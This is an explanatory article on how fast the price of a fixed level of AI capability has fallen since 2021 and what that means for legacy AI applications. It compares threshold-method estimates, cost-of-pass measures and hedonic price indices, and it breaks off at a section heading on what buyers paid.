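# The falling price of AI capability and its effect on older AI applications

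## What are a fixed level of capability and a legacy AI application?

The price of AI capability is what a buyer pays for an AI model to do a piece of work to a given standard. It has fallen many-fold since 2021, mostly because developers keep releasing new models that do the same work for less. Published estimates of the rate of decline range from about 40% a year to thirteenfold a year. The fall is hardest on people who already own an AI system, because that system was designed around the models and prices of an earlier year.

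The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text from a huge body of existing text. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output. Running the trained model to get an answer is called inference. The developer pays for training up front, while inference costs money each time someone uses the model.

A general model is a large language model sold for many tasks and steered by written instructions, called a prompt. A specialised model is trained for a single task or field, often by fine-tuning, which means training an existing general model further on examples of the task. Developers release their models as a series of versions, each a fixed set of weights with its own name and price. The most capable versions at any date are called frontier models. Some developers publish the weights, so any company with suitable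 computers can run these open-weight models and compete on price to serve them. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, where the customer's software sends a request and gets back a reply.

### Tokens and the bill

Providers bill for text by the token, which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that a token of English text is about four characters, or three quarters of a word. Customers send input tokens, and the model generates output tokens. Each type has its own price, usually quoted per million tokens, and output typically costs several times as much as input. OpenAI calculates the bill by multiplying the number of tokens in each category by that category's rate and adding the results.

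The list price is the rate a provider posts publicly, before discounts or temporary offers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its rate card that promotional pricing is not a list price and doesn't change one.

Take a call with 2,000 input tokens, or about 1,500 words (a long letter plus instructions, say), and 500 output tokens, or about 375 words. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the frontier model Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The input comes to 2,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = 1.6 cents and the output to 500 × $40 / 1,000,000 = 2 cents, for a total of 3.6 cents. The reply is a quarter as long as the request and costs more. The same call on other Claude versions, at the list prices Anthropic currently posts, works out like this:

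| Model version | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (an older version) | $15 / $75 | 6.75 cents |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | 3.6 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1.8 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 0.9 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.045 cents |

The spread from top to bottom is 150-fold. Anthropic sells Haiku 5.5, the cheapest, for high-volume jobs such as classification and routing.

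The table assumes that every version splits the text into the same number of tokens, which isn't quite true. Anthropic changed its tokenizer, which does the splitting, with Opus 4.7, and warns that the new one may produce up to 35% more tokens from the same text. In the worst case, a text that is a million tokens on Opus 4.1 is 1.35 million on Opus 5.5 and costs $5.40 to send. That is 64% less than the original $15, while the posted price per token fell 73%.

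Some charges depend on how the customer uses the model. Anthropic halves its token prices for batches of requests that can wait, and it charges much less for input it has recently processed and stored (prompt caching). In Anthropic's example, a one-hour coding session on Opus 5.5 with 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens costs 58 cents, including 8 cents for running time. If 40,000 of those input tokens come from the cache, the total drops to 42.8 cents.

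Hidden output can raise the cost of a call. Many recent models generate reasoning tokens, which are working notes that don't appear in the answer, and OpenAI bills these as output. If the model in the 3.6-cent example produced 2,000 reasoning tokens before its 500 visible ones, and the provider billed them as output, the call would cost 11.6 cents.

A lower token price doesn't guarantee a cheaper job. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported average costs on FrontierCode 2.0, a test of whether a model's code change is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at its High effort setting. Opus 5.5, at half the token price, averaged $12.82 at its Max setting for a nearly identical score. Because the settings differ, these figures don't establish how the models compare in general, but they do show that the price of a capability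 has to be the price of the finished work.

### Better for the same money, or the same for less

Progress in AI models can give buyers better results at the same price or the same results at a lower price. GPT-6.2 Sol is an example of the first kind. OpenAI's price page, *Flagship models*, lists it at the same $2 and $10 as its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol, and OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens in its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The second kind is the one that matters here.

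Most releases mix the two, which makes the second kind hard to see in any one product. Franzen (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that the two models, released in September 2026, cost at most half as much as their predecessors and did better on benchmarks. To separate the price cut from the improvement, one has to compare what it costs to reach the same standard of work at different dates. That standard is a fixed capability level, and in practice it is usually a given score on a given test.

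The main weakness of the idea of a "fixed level of capability" is that it depends on the measure chosen, so two people who choose different measures can get quite different rates of price decline from the same set of models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, published in November 2026, provides an example. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.1 scored 61.5% and Opus 5.5 scored 61.2% against the test's written requirements. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens and Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, so a buyer who needs about 61% on this measure can pay 60% less per token, though the two models may use different numbers of tokens, as noted above. But Opus 5.5 is well ahead in the same test's head-to-head ranking, at 1,800 points to 1,669, and on FrontierCode 2.0, at 45.5% to 32.4%.

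Choosing a measure of capability is easier for many practical jobs, because the job determines what is needed. An insurer that uses a model to send incoming letters to the right department needs a certain accuracy at that task, and gains little from a model that can also do physics. The standard stays roughly the same while the price of meeting it falls.

Providers often keep an old version at its old price and charge less for a new one, so a customer who doesn't switch keeps paying the old rate. Opus 4.1 still costs $15 and $75, while Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20. OpenAI still charges $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, while GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 and $40.

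### Legacy AI applications

A legacy AI application is a product or internal system built around a specialised model or an older general model, whose design reflects what models could do and what they cost at the time. It may still work well, and it may be as recent as 2023. There are roughly three kinds, which differ in who pays for what.

The oldest kind is the model trained for one task. A typical example is a complaint classifier, which assigns each customer complaint to a category, such as mortgages or debt collection, so that the right team gets it. Italy's insurance supervisor, IVASS, has experimented with AI to classify complaints and make them easier to handle, according to the OECD's *Approaches by Italian financial authorities to promote safe AI deployment*.

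People have to label examples by hand before they can train a classifier of this sort, and labelling is often the main expense. *Which Model Shall I Choose?* (2023) compares the costs of different approaches to sorting text. Crowdworkers or an online labelling service can make simple judgements, such as whether a review is positive or negative. Categories that require background knowledge normally need in-house experts, at least to check the labels, which takes longer and costs more. The owner also pays for training, maintenance and a server that has to be available however many complaints arrive. If the firm launches a product that generates a new sort of complaint, for example, somebody has to label new examples and retrain the model. An owner that runs the model on its own machines pays no token charges, so an extra complaint costs almost nothing until the server is full.

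A general model turns that structure upside down, with little to pay at the start and a charge for every call. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which takes complaints about banks and lenders, received about 994,000 of them in 2021. If each needed a call of the size in the worked example, a year's worth would cost about $36,000 on Fable 5.2 and about $450 on Haiku 5.5. (This says nothing about whether Haiku would sort them as well, and whether the switch pays depends on volume and on what the owner has already spent.)

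Fine-tuning is a middle option between these two arrangements. The owner still needs labelled examples, but fewer, because the model already handles language. The provider can also do the hosting. OpenAI charges $25 per million tokens to train its general model GPT-4.1 on a customer's examples, so two million tokens cost $50 for each pass through the data, very likely less than the labelling. Using the tuned model then costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. But OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and existing tuned models will run only until the company retires their base models.

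Other firms rented a single-purpose hosted service instead of training or running a model. One such service was Microsoft's Language Understanding, or LUIS, which predicted the overall meaning of what a person typed or said to a chatbot, along with the relevant details. From "move my delivery to Thursday", an application might want the intention (reschedule) and the detail (Thursday). The customer wrote and labelled example sentences for its own business. Microsoft trained and hosted the model and charged by the request rather than by the token.

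The customer couldn't control how long the service would last. Microsoft stopped letting customers create new LUIS resources in October 2022, and scheduled the web portal to close on 31 October 2025 and the service itself to end on 31 March 2026. Since that date every request to LUIS has failed, as Microsoft warns in its migration guide. Customers could export their data and import it into a successor called Conversational Language Understanding, so the labelled sentences kept some value. But customers had to do the moving and re-testing themselves, which is a maintenance cost even though Microsoft didn't bill them for it.

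The newest legacy applications are built on older general models. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe a case from their own company, Tursio, whose product lets business users question a database in plain English. Tursio built it in 2023 on GPT-4-32k, an OpenAI model. For each question, the software makes an average of 33 model calls and uses the replies to assemble a database query from standard operations such as filtering, joining and sorting. Together, the calls use about 6,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, or about 180 and 30 per call. The prompts, rules and code that an application wraps around a model in this way, to make up for the model's weaknesses, are called scaffolding.

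An application like this needs no labelled training set and no server for the model. Its operator pays for tokens instead. At $2 and $10 per million tokens, a Tursio question would cost 2.2 cents, and at GPT-6 Luna's launch price of $0.10 and $0.50 it would cost about a tenth of a cent. Maintaining the scaffolding can be a heavier burden, because prompts that work with one model version may not work with the next. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it would shut down GPT-4-32k a year later. When Tursio ran its old prompts on newer models, they passed 98% of the company's tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview, against 100% on the original model. The failures, such as invented column names and missing sort instructions, were enough to break the company's automated release process. One old prompt had told the model in a few short sentences to extract filters from a question. Its replacement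 specified the output format and included eight formatting rules and worked examples. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test. OpenAI has now announced that it will retire GPT-4.1 too.

*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) helps show how typical Tursio's trouble is. Kim collected code changes that public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub made to replace models their providers had retired. Applications that only sent prompts needed a median of 6 added lines across 2 files. Fine-tuned applications needed 693 lines across 14 files, because a new base model makes the tuned weights useless. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, because only 62 of the 3,931 changes involved fine-tuning and Kim inferred each application's type from the code in the change. The gap was still large in the subset that human coders checked, where the more complex applications, including fine-tuned ones,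 needed between 224 and 411 lines and those that only sent prompts needed 7.

Six lines also seems low for a product like Tursio's, which is probably much bigger than the typical project in Kim's sample. A line count leaves out testing as well. To prepare for the next change of model, Tursio drew up 110 test questions from its customers' past use. Tripathi and colleagues report that good questions took time to write, required a close understanding of the data and still had to be checked by a person.

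## How fast has the cost of a given test score fallen?

If a capability level is defined as a test score, its price at any date is the cost of the cheapest model that achieves that score. Researchers who have tracked this price since 2021 report that it has fallen by anywhere from fivefold to several hundredfold a year. They mostly look at the same models, and much of the difference between their estimates comes from choices that the headline figures don't show.

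### The threshold method

Nearly all the estimates use some version of one procedure. Researchers choose a test and a score, then record, for each date, the price of the cheapest model on sale that reaches that score. The price stays the same until somebody sells a qualifying model for less, so its graph looks like a staircase. Finally, they fit a straight line to the logarithm of the price against time.

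Adamczewski (2025), in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, measured how fast the price of a given score fell on six tests for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI published the underlying prices, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. One of the scores is 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects. GPT-4 reached that score in March 2023.

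| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 86% | Price per million tokens | Price on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | $66.21 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | $11.00 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 | $2.63 |
| 23 May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 | $2.44 |
| 5 February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 | $0.35 |

Each price combines input and output tokens in a single figure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88% in June 2024 but isn't in the table, because it cost $6.00 and Gemini 1.5 Pro had already reached the level for $2.19.

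The line is fitted to the logarithm of price because a price that falls by the same proportion every year makes a straight line on a log scale. If the line is log P = a − bt, with t in years and natural logarithms, the price falls by a factor of e^b each year. Here b is about 2.76, so the price of GPT-4's MMLU score fell about 16-fold a year. The last column shows that the fit is rough. The line puts GPT-4 at $66, when buyers paid $37.50, and GPT-4o at about a third of its real price.

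### Epoch AI's 2026 study

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low price per answer, so *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman and Emberson, 2026) measures the cost of answering questions instead. The study, done for Epoch AI, works out the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill at successive dates since 2023. The cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter. At that rate, the same performance costs 53% as much after one quarter and about 8% as much (0.53⁴) after a year, which is the thirteenfold annual fall in the headline.

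*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes the study and gives some of the variation behind its average. The cost of a given score fell 39–43% a quarter on games, or by a factor of 7 to 10 a year, and 50–52% a quarter on mathematics, or by a factor of 16 to 19 a year. The difference of roughly ten percentage points a quarter compounds to about a factor of two each year.

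The age of the level makes a bigger difference. When models first reach a score, its cost falls at 66% a quarter, an annual pace of 75-fold. Two years later the pace is down to 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can briefly charge a premium when it is first to reach a level, and that competition and better technology then wear the premium away. So the owner of a legacy application that needs only a two-year-old level of performance should expect something nearer fivefold a year than thirteenfold. (By then the level is usually so cheap that the remaining saving is small in dollars.)

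The cost also falls unevenly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it hardly changed between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in the middle of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

Roodman and Bye also compare AI with older technologies and find that its price has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. TechSpot points out that the series for computing stops in 2001 and that the AI figures from before 2023 rest partly on extrapolation. The gaps are so large that the ranking is probably still right, but the exact multiples may be wrong.

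The study's best-known example uses GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% at an average cost of 30 cents a question. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheap models, scored about the same for $0.0004 a question. Roodman and Bye put the drop at 725-fold in just under 18 months. At that score, the cost of running all 198 questions fell from about $59 to about 8 cents.

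Roodman and Bye date the release of o3 to 31 January 2025, and Tabarrok's *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) and TechSpot repeat the month. But the model OpenAI released that day was o3-mini, which was smaller and much cheaper. The full o3 followed in April. The cost of 30 cents per question suggests that the full o3 was the model tested. That amount would buy about 68,000 tokens at o3-mini's launch price of $4.40 per million output tokens, which is a lot of reasoning for one multiple-choice question, but 7,500 at o3's launch price of $40. The name is therefore probably right and the date wrong. If so, the drop took between 15 and 16 months, and the annual pace was about 165-fold instead of 80-fold.

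OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, to 20 cents per million input tokens, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The cut came one day short of 18 months after 31 January 2025, so the $0.0004 per answer is very likely based on the new price. At the old price, the same answers would have cost about $0.002 each, and the fall would have been about 145-fold.

The example also shows why it matters to measure cost per question, since token prices alone would miss the savings from shorter answers. If the early model was o3, the price of output tokens fell by a factor of 33, from $40 per million to the $1.20 that *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gives for Luna. The rest of the drop came from shorter answers. At Luna's price, $0.0004 pays for at most 333 output tokens, against 7,500 for o3, a factor of about 22.

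### Earlier and rival estimates

The often-quoted figure of a tenfold price fall per year comes from *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Appenzeller chose an MMLU score of 42, which only GPT-3 could reach in November 2021, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later, a small open-weight model, Llama 3.2 3B, reached it for $0.06, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. For a score of 83, the price fell about 62-fold between March 2023 and November 2024, or roughly 12-fold a year. Epoch AI's separately collected prices also show a fall of about 12-fold a year for GPT-3's own score, so the early history looks fairly solid.

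Adamczewski's March 2025 study found a far wider range, with the price of reaching a given score falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. The price of matching GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 40 a year. The slowest falls were for scores that GPT-3.5 Turbo had set in 2023, such as its 68% on MMLU. Epoch AI warned that the fastest falls had all happened in the previous year and might not last.

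The 900 deserves a closer look because people repeat it so often. It appears to belong to GPT-4o's GPQA Diamond score of 53%, which has only four prices behind it:

- GPT-4o at $7.50 in May 2024
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00 in June
- Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 in September
- Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft, at $0.12 in December

The measured price fell 62-fold in seven months. The line through those points has a slope of about 880-fold a year, but prices never fell that much over an actual year. The slope also depends heavily on Phi 4, a small model that matched GPT-4o on this test but fell short of GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, a score that GPT-4o beat. Without Phi 4, the next cheapest models to qualify are DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the slope drops about sixfold to about 150-fold a year, which is still very fast.

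The estimate also depends on how the line is fitted. *inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* (2025) applies the threshold method to WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual machine-learning coding tasks. GPT-4's June 2023 performance cost about 60 cents a task, and in 2025 Llama 3.3 70B could match it for about 0.14 cents. The post fits the line three ways, treating the scatter as error in the cost, in the date or in both. The resulting halving times are 2.4, 1.7 and 2.0 months respectively, and these small differences imply very different annual falls of about 33-fold, 145-fold and 65-fold.

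Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found much slower progress, 5 to 10 times a year. They used GPQA Diamond, AIME (competition mathematics) and SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software). For each model they multiplied the tokens it used on the test by the lowest token prices on offer at the time. Instead of fixing one score, they ran a regression:

log(cost of running the test) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (time)

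The regression uses a transformed score that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in log cost at a given score. The main results leave out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost, because a buyer who cares only about these would not choose it. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the yearly fall shrank by almost a factor of two.

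They give three reasons for coming out so far below Epoch AI's 2025 numbers. They priced the whole test, which picks up the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and so miss the first rush after ChatGPT. And they had almost ten times as many models per fit, with 93 on GPQA Diamond. (SWE-bench Verified had only 19, and the result there is correspondingly loose.)

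Costs have fallen even faster in more recent data. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 analysis by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, puts the cost of a given level of performance at about a thirtieth of what it was a year before, based on costs per task measured by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
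| Appenzeller | tokens | 2021–2024 | 10× |
| Adamczewski | tokens | 2021–2025 | 9× to 900× |
| *inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* | a coding task | 2023–2025 | about 65× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a run of the test | 2024–2025 | 5× to 10× |
| CatalystNeuro | a task | year to August 2026 | about 30× |
| Roodman and Emberson | a question | 2023–2026 | 13× |

The thirteenfold estimate currently seems the best single figure for test scores. It covers a long period, counts the tokens and averages over several kinds of test, while the largest estimates come from short windows or a single benchmark. It is slightly above the range of Gundlach and colleagues, probably in part because their data end before the sharp drops of mid-2026. Price indices show much smaller falls because they follow the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each score.

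### The cost of one correct answer

A test score is an average over many questions, but a buyer usually wants one correct answer. In *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), Erol and colleagues proposed measuring the expected cost of getting that answer, which they call the cost-of-pass. If an attempt costs C and succeeds with probability R, the buyer needs 1/R attempts on average, so the cost-of-pass is C/R.

Suppose a small model costs 1 cent per attempt and solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time. Its cost-of-pass is 1 / 0.20 = 5 cents. A larger model costs 4 cents per attempt and solves the same kind of problem 95% of the time, so its cost-of-pass is 4 / 0.95, or about 4.2 cents. The larger model is cheaper per correct answer, even though each attempt costs four times as much.

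Erol and colleagues then define the frontier cost-of-pass as the lowest figure among all available models and a human expert, so the expert's figure is a ceiling. A model that charges 10 cents per try and succeeds once in a hundred tries has a cost-of-pass of $10, but if an expert would solve the problem for $5, the frontier is $5. They tracked the frontier for about a year and found that the cost of complex quantitative problems roughly halved every few months. Gundlach and colleagues quote the annual falls as 24.5-fold on MATH 500 and 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, whose problems are harder. The ceiling may explain some of that gap, since a problem that no model could reliably solve starts at the expert's price rather than a far higher one.

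The formula assumes that the buyer can recognise a correct answer on sight. If checking each attempt takes a person 50 cents' worth of time, the small model costs (1 + 50) / 0.20 = 255 cents per correct answer and the larger one (4 + 50) / 0.95 = 57 cents. Further price falls would then make little difference, since making both models free would save only 5 cents per correct answer on the small model and 4 cents on the larger one.

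The size of the fall also depends on whether one looks at the cheapest model or a typical one. In *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about analog circuits, the cost of reaching a given score fell sharply. But the median cost of a correct answer fell only from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents on the questions that models answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026. Newer models write longer answers, and for any one question the length grew faster than token prices fell. All of the saving came from cheaper models that had become able to answer. A buyer who always moves to the newest version of the same product line may therefore see very little of the thirteenfold fall.

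### Weak points of the method

If a benchmark's questions get into a model's training data, a small model can score well without being good at the subject, and the price of the score then falls faster than the price of the ability. Appenzeller raised this concern about MMLU in 2024, adding that developers might train on the test deliberately. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much such contamination can matter, using a price index that holds benchmark quality constant. Leaving out the benchmarks flagged for contamination barely changed the ranking of models (a match of 0.998, where 1 is perfect), but it changed the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6. Epoch AI has since begun auditing benchmarks for quality (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

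A test score can mislead even when the test questions have not leaked into a model's training data. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 67% on HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs. Three months later, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 71% and cost $3.25 per million tokens, compared with $37.50 for GPT-4. By the threshold method, the price of GPT-4's coding ability had fallen 91% in those three months. But GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68% on MMLU, compared with 86% for GPT-4, so it was not a general replacement for GPT-4.

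**Saturated tests.** Once most models score near the top of a test, their scores no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. A similar problem occurs at low thresholds. In Epoch AI's data, the final price for matching GPT-3's 43.9% on MMLU is that of Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scores 75%. The method ignores this extra capability, so it understates the fall in price, whereas leaks lead it to overstate the fall.

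The measured rate of decline depends on which score is chosen. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the top group but only 1.7-fold in the bottom group. An author who picks a high, recent score will therefore report a much faster fall than one who picks an old score, where the rate is closer to that of ordinary technology. Release order also matters. The WeirdML post notes that o1-preview and o1-mini came out together, and that if the expensive o1-preview had come out a day earlier, one of the cost curves would have begun with a huge drop.

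The last few points of a score can also be very expensive. On *Razavi-Bench*, models can score about 88% for under $3 in total for all 150 answers. A score of about 95% costs around $8, and the final 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20. The top score therefore costs roughly ten times as much as 88% on the same day.

In a comment under Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr objects that AI companies lose money with their investors' support, so part of the fall in price may be a subsidy to users. Lehr expects the curve would be "much flatter" if prices covered those losses. Some of the fall may well be subsidy, but the subsidy would have to be very large to explain much of it. A thirteenfold fall each year for three years is about 2,200-fold in total. If providers charged full cost at the start and half of it at the end, true cost would have fallen about 1,100-fold, or tenfold a year.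 For true cost to have fallen only fivefold a year, providers would have to be charging about an eighteenth of their costs by the end. Open-weight models are a useful check, because many hosts compete to sell them and have less reason to run at a loss. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for open-weight models fell only slightly more slowly than those for closed models. A subsidy matters more to someone planning ahead, since a provider can withdraw it.

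**Scores and useful work.** This seems to me the most serious problem.

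## Why do price indices show smaller falls?

Economists track prices with an index, which records what the same goods cost from one month to the next. Most of the indices they have built for AI models fall by between 7% and 71% a year, and one rises. Epoch AI, by contrast, found that the cost of reaching a given test score falls thirteenfold a year, or by 92%. The two kinds of study cover many of the same models, but they count different prices and weight them differently.

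Goods change while economists track their prices, and computers are the classic example. The US consumer price index for computers fell by about three quarters between 2005 and 2018. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that this means a machine with the characteristics of a standard 2005 computer would have cost three quarters less, not that people spent three quarters less on a computer. Few people in 2018 wanted such a machine, but the owner of a legacy AI application often does want the same capability at a lower price, because the application's job hasn't changed.

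### Two ways to hold quality constant

A matched-model index averages the monthly price changes of models that were also on sale the month before, then chains the averages together. A new model enters the comparison only in its second month, when it has an earlier price to compare with. If it launched at a lower price than older models of similar capability, the index leaves out that saving.

Zhu illustrates the problem with a hypothetical market in which three models, with capabilities of 1, 2 and 4, launch in turn at $10, $9 and $8. Each time a new model launches, the price of every older model falls by ten cents.

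| | Model A (capability 1) | Model B (capability 2) | Model C (capability 4) | Lowest price per unit of capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.00 | | | $10.00 |
| B arrives | $9.90 | $9.00 | | $4.50 |
| C arrives | $9.80 | $8.90 | $8.00 | $2.00 |

The matched-model index falls 2% over the whole period, while the price of a unit of capability falls 80%.

Dividing price by capability assumes that a model of capability 4 is worth four times as much as a model of capability 1, and a test score can't establish that. A hedonic index relies on the market's own prices instead. The economist runs a regression on all the models and months together:

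log(price) = α + β × (capability) + (effect of the month)

Here β is how much more sellers charge for an extra unit of capability among models on sale at the same time. The month effects make up the index and measure how the price of a model of constant capability changes over time.

In another invented market, models of capability 1, 2 and 3 cost $1, $4 and $16 in the first year, so each extra unit of capability multiplies the price by four and half a unit doubles it. In the second year, three new models with capabilities of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 replace them at the same prices. The average price is unchanged, and a matched-model index can't be calculated because no model is sold in both years. But a model of capability 1.5 would have cost $2 in the first year and costs $1 in the second, so the hedonic index falls by half. In general, the change in the log of the index is the change in the average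 log price minus β times the change in average capability.

The regression only works if strong, expensive models and weak, cheap ones are on sale together. It would fail on models A, B and C, because the newest is both the best and the cheapest. The estimated price of capability would be slightly negative, and the index would fall by only 2% or 3%. The real market is less extreme, but it contains outclassed models at their old prices, such as Claude Opus 4.1, and these probably lower β. A hedonic index of everything on sale should therefore fall more slowly than the price of the cheapest adequate model.

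### Zhu's index

Zhu's data consist of 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, and 4,605 benchmark scores. Many of the older prices come from archived copies of web pages. Each price is an average of the input and output prices, weighted three to one toward input.

No benchmark covers every model, so Zhu put the models on a single capability scale, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who sat different exams:

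log(s / (1 − s)) = a × (θ − d) + error

The score s is a proportion, θ is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. GPQA Diamond is the reference, with a = 1 and d = 0, so a model with θ = 0 should score 50% on it, one with θ = 1 about 73% and one with θ = 2 about 88%. Ten anchor benchmarks, which have enough scores from both before and after July 2024, put older and newer models on the same scale.

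From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or 7%, while the hedonic index fell by 0.51, or about 40%. The 95% interval for the hedonic index is a fall of 0.11 to 0.89 a year, or 10% to 59%. On the central estimate, the matched-model method missed 86% of the log decline.

The hedonic decline came entirely from rising capability. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year in logs. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the 18 months, which was equivalent to a price fall of 0.58 a year at the market's going rate for capability. Subtracting the 0.07 rise in list prices gives a hedonic decline of 0.51 a year.

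The decline came in steps when cheap new models arrived, and half of it came in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini entered the data in February, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in September. GPT-5 nano alone accounts for 43% of the September step. Models already on sale moved the log index by no more than 0.002 in either month.

The index then stopped falling. It rose by 0.05 from January to July 2026, with an interval from −0.19 to +0.28, so it may have moved in either direction. This seems inconsistent with the sharp drops in mid-2026 described earlier. Timing probably explains part of the difference, since OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July, almost certainly too late for the index to include it.

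Zhu also collected prices for August, and including them raises the annual rate to 0.73, the headline result in the paper's first version. But the August prices came from live web pages instead of the archive. Of July's 295 listings, 286 were missing in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new, which looks much more like a change of source than a change in the market. The median price change among the 203 models Zhu could trace across both months was zero. Dropping August seems right, although Zhu acknowledges deciding to do so after seeing the result.

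Zhu also tried to price a completed task by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. In logs, one version of this index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48. All the intervals include zero, so Zhu could not establish any fall per task. This is weak evidence against Epoch AI's thirteenfold figure because the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu applied to every earlier month. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study.

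The choice of index also matters for national statistics. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in the consumer price index by matched models, with no hedonic adjustment. Suppose revenue from selling AI models rose 50% in a year. Real output then grew by a factor of about 1.6 (1.5 / 0.93) if prices fell 7%, or 2.5 (1.5 / 0.6) if they fell 40%. Economists quoted by Conversable Economist think AI is hard to see in GDP partly because the price of a given capability falls almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) have proposed a separate measure of quality-adjusted AI production.

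### Six suspect benchmarks

Zhu checked whether models from different years, but with the same overall capability, scored differently on each anchor. They did on six of the nine anchors with enough data: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, GSM8K, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and the ARC science questions. Leaked test questions would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between models from different years. Comparing models released before and after a benchmark's publication would be a more direct test, but Zhu couldn't do this for most of the anchors because they are older than nearly every model in the data.

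Zhu then rebuilt the scale without the six. As noted earlier, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the rate of price decline did.

| How Zhu handled error in the capability estimates | Annual fall in logs, all ten anchors | Annual fall in logs, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Draw 20 plausible values for each model (the main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Pull imprecise estimates toward the average for models that entered at the same time | 0.75 | 0.35 |
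| Treat the best estimate as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The hedonic index depends on how far apart models are in capability, and a ranking doesn't show those distances. In the earlier example, the first year's models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3, the second year's have 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the prices are $1, $4 and $16 each year. A different set of benchmarks might put the first year's models at 1, 3 and 5 and the second year's at 1.5, 3.5 and 5.5. All six models would be in the same order, and the yearly gain would still be half a unit. But the price would quadruple over two units instead of one, so half a unit would be worth only a 41% higher price. The index would therefore fall 29% instead of 50%, even though the models and prices are the same.

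Much the same happened in the real data. When Zhu treated the best estimates as exact, removing the six benchmarks barely changed the gain in average capability, which was 1.55 standard deviations instead of 1.48. But the typical price of one standard deviation of capability, measured in logs, fell by about half, from 1.00 to 0.48.

The reliability of the 40% estimate depends partly on whether the six benchmarks are contaminated, which Zhu's test can't determine. Without those benchmarks, the estimated fall is between 29% and 32% a year, and only one of the three intervals excludes zero. The main method also tends to understate the price of capability, because Zhu drew the plausible values without using price information, which biases β toward zero. The full range of 29% to 59% therefore describes the result better than 40% does.

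### What buyers paid

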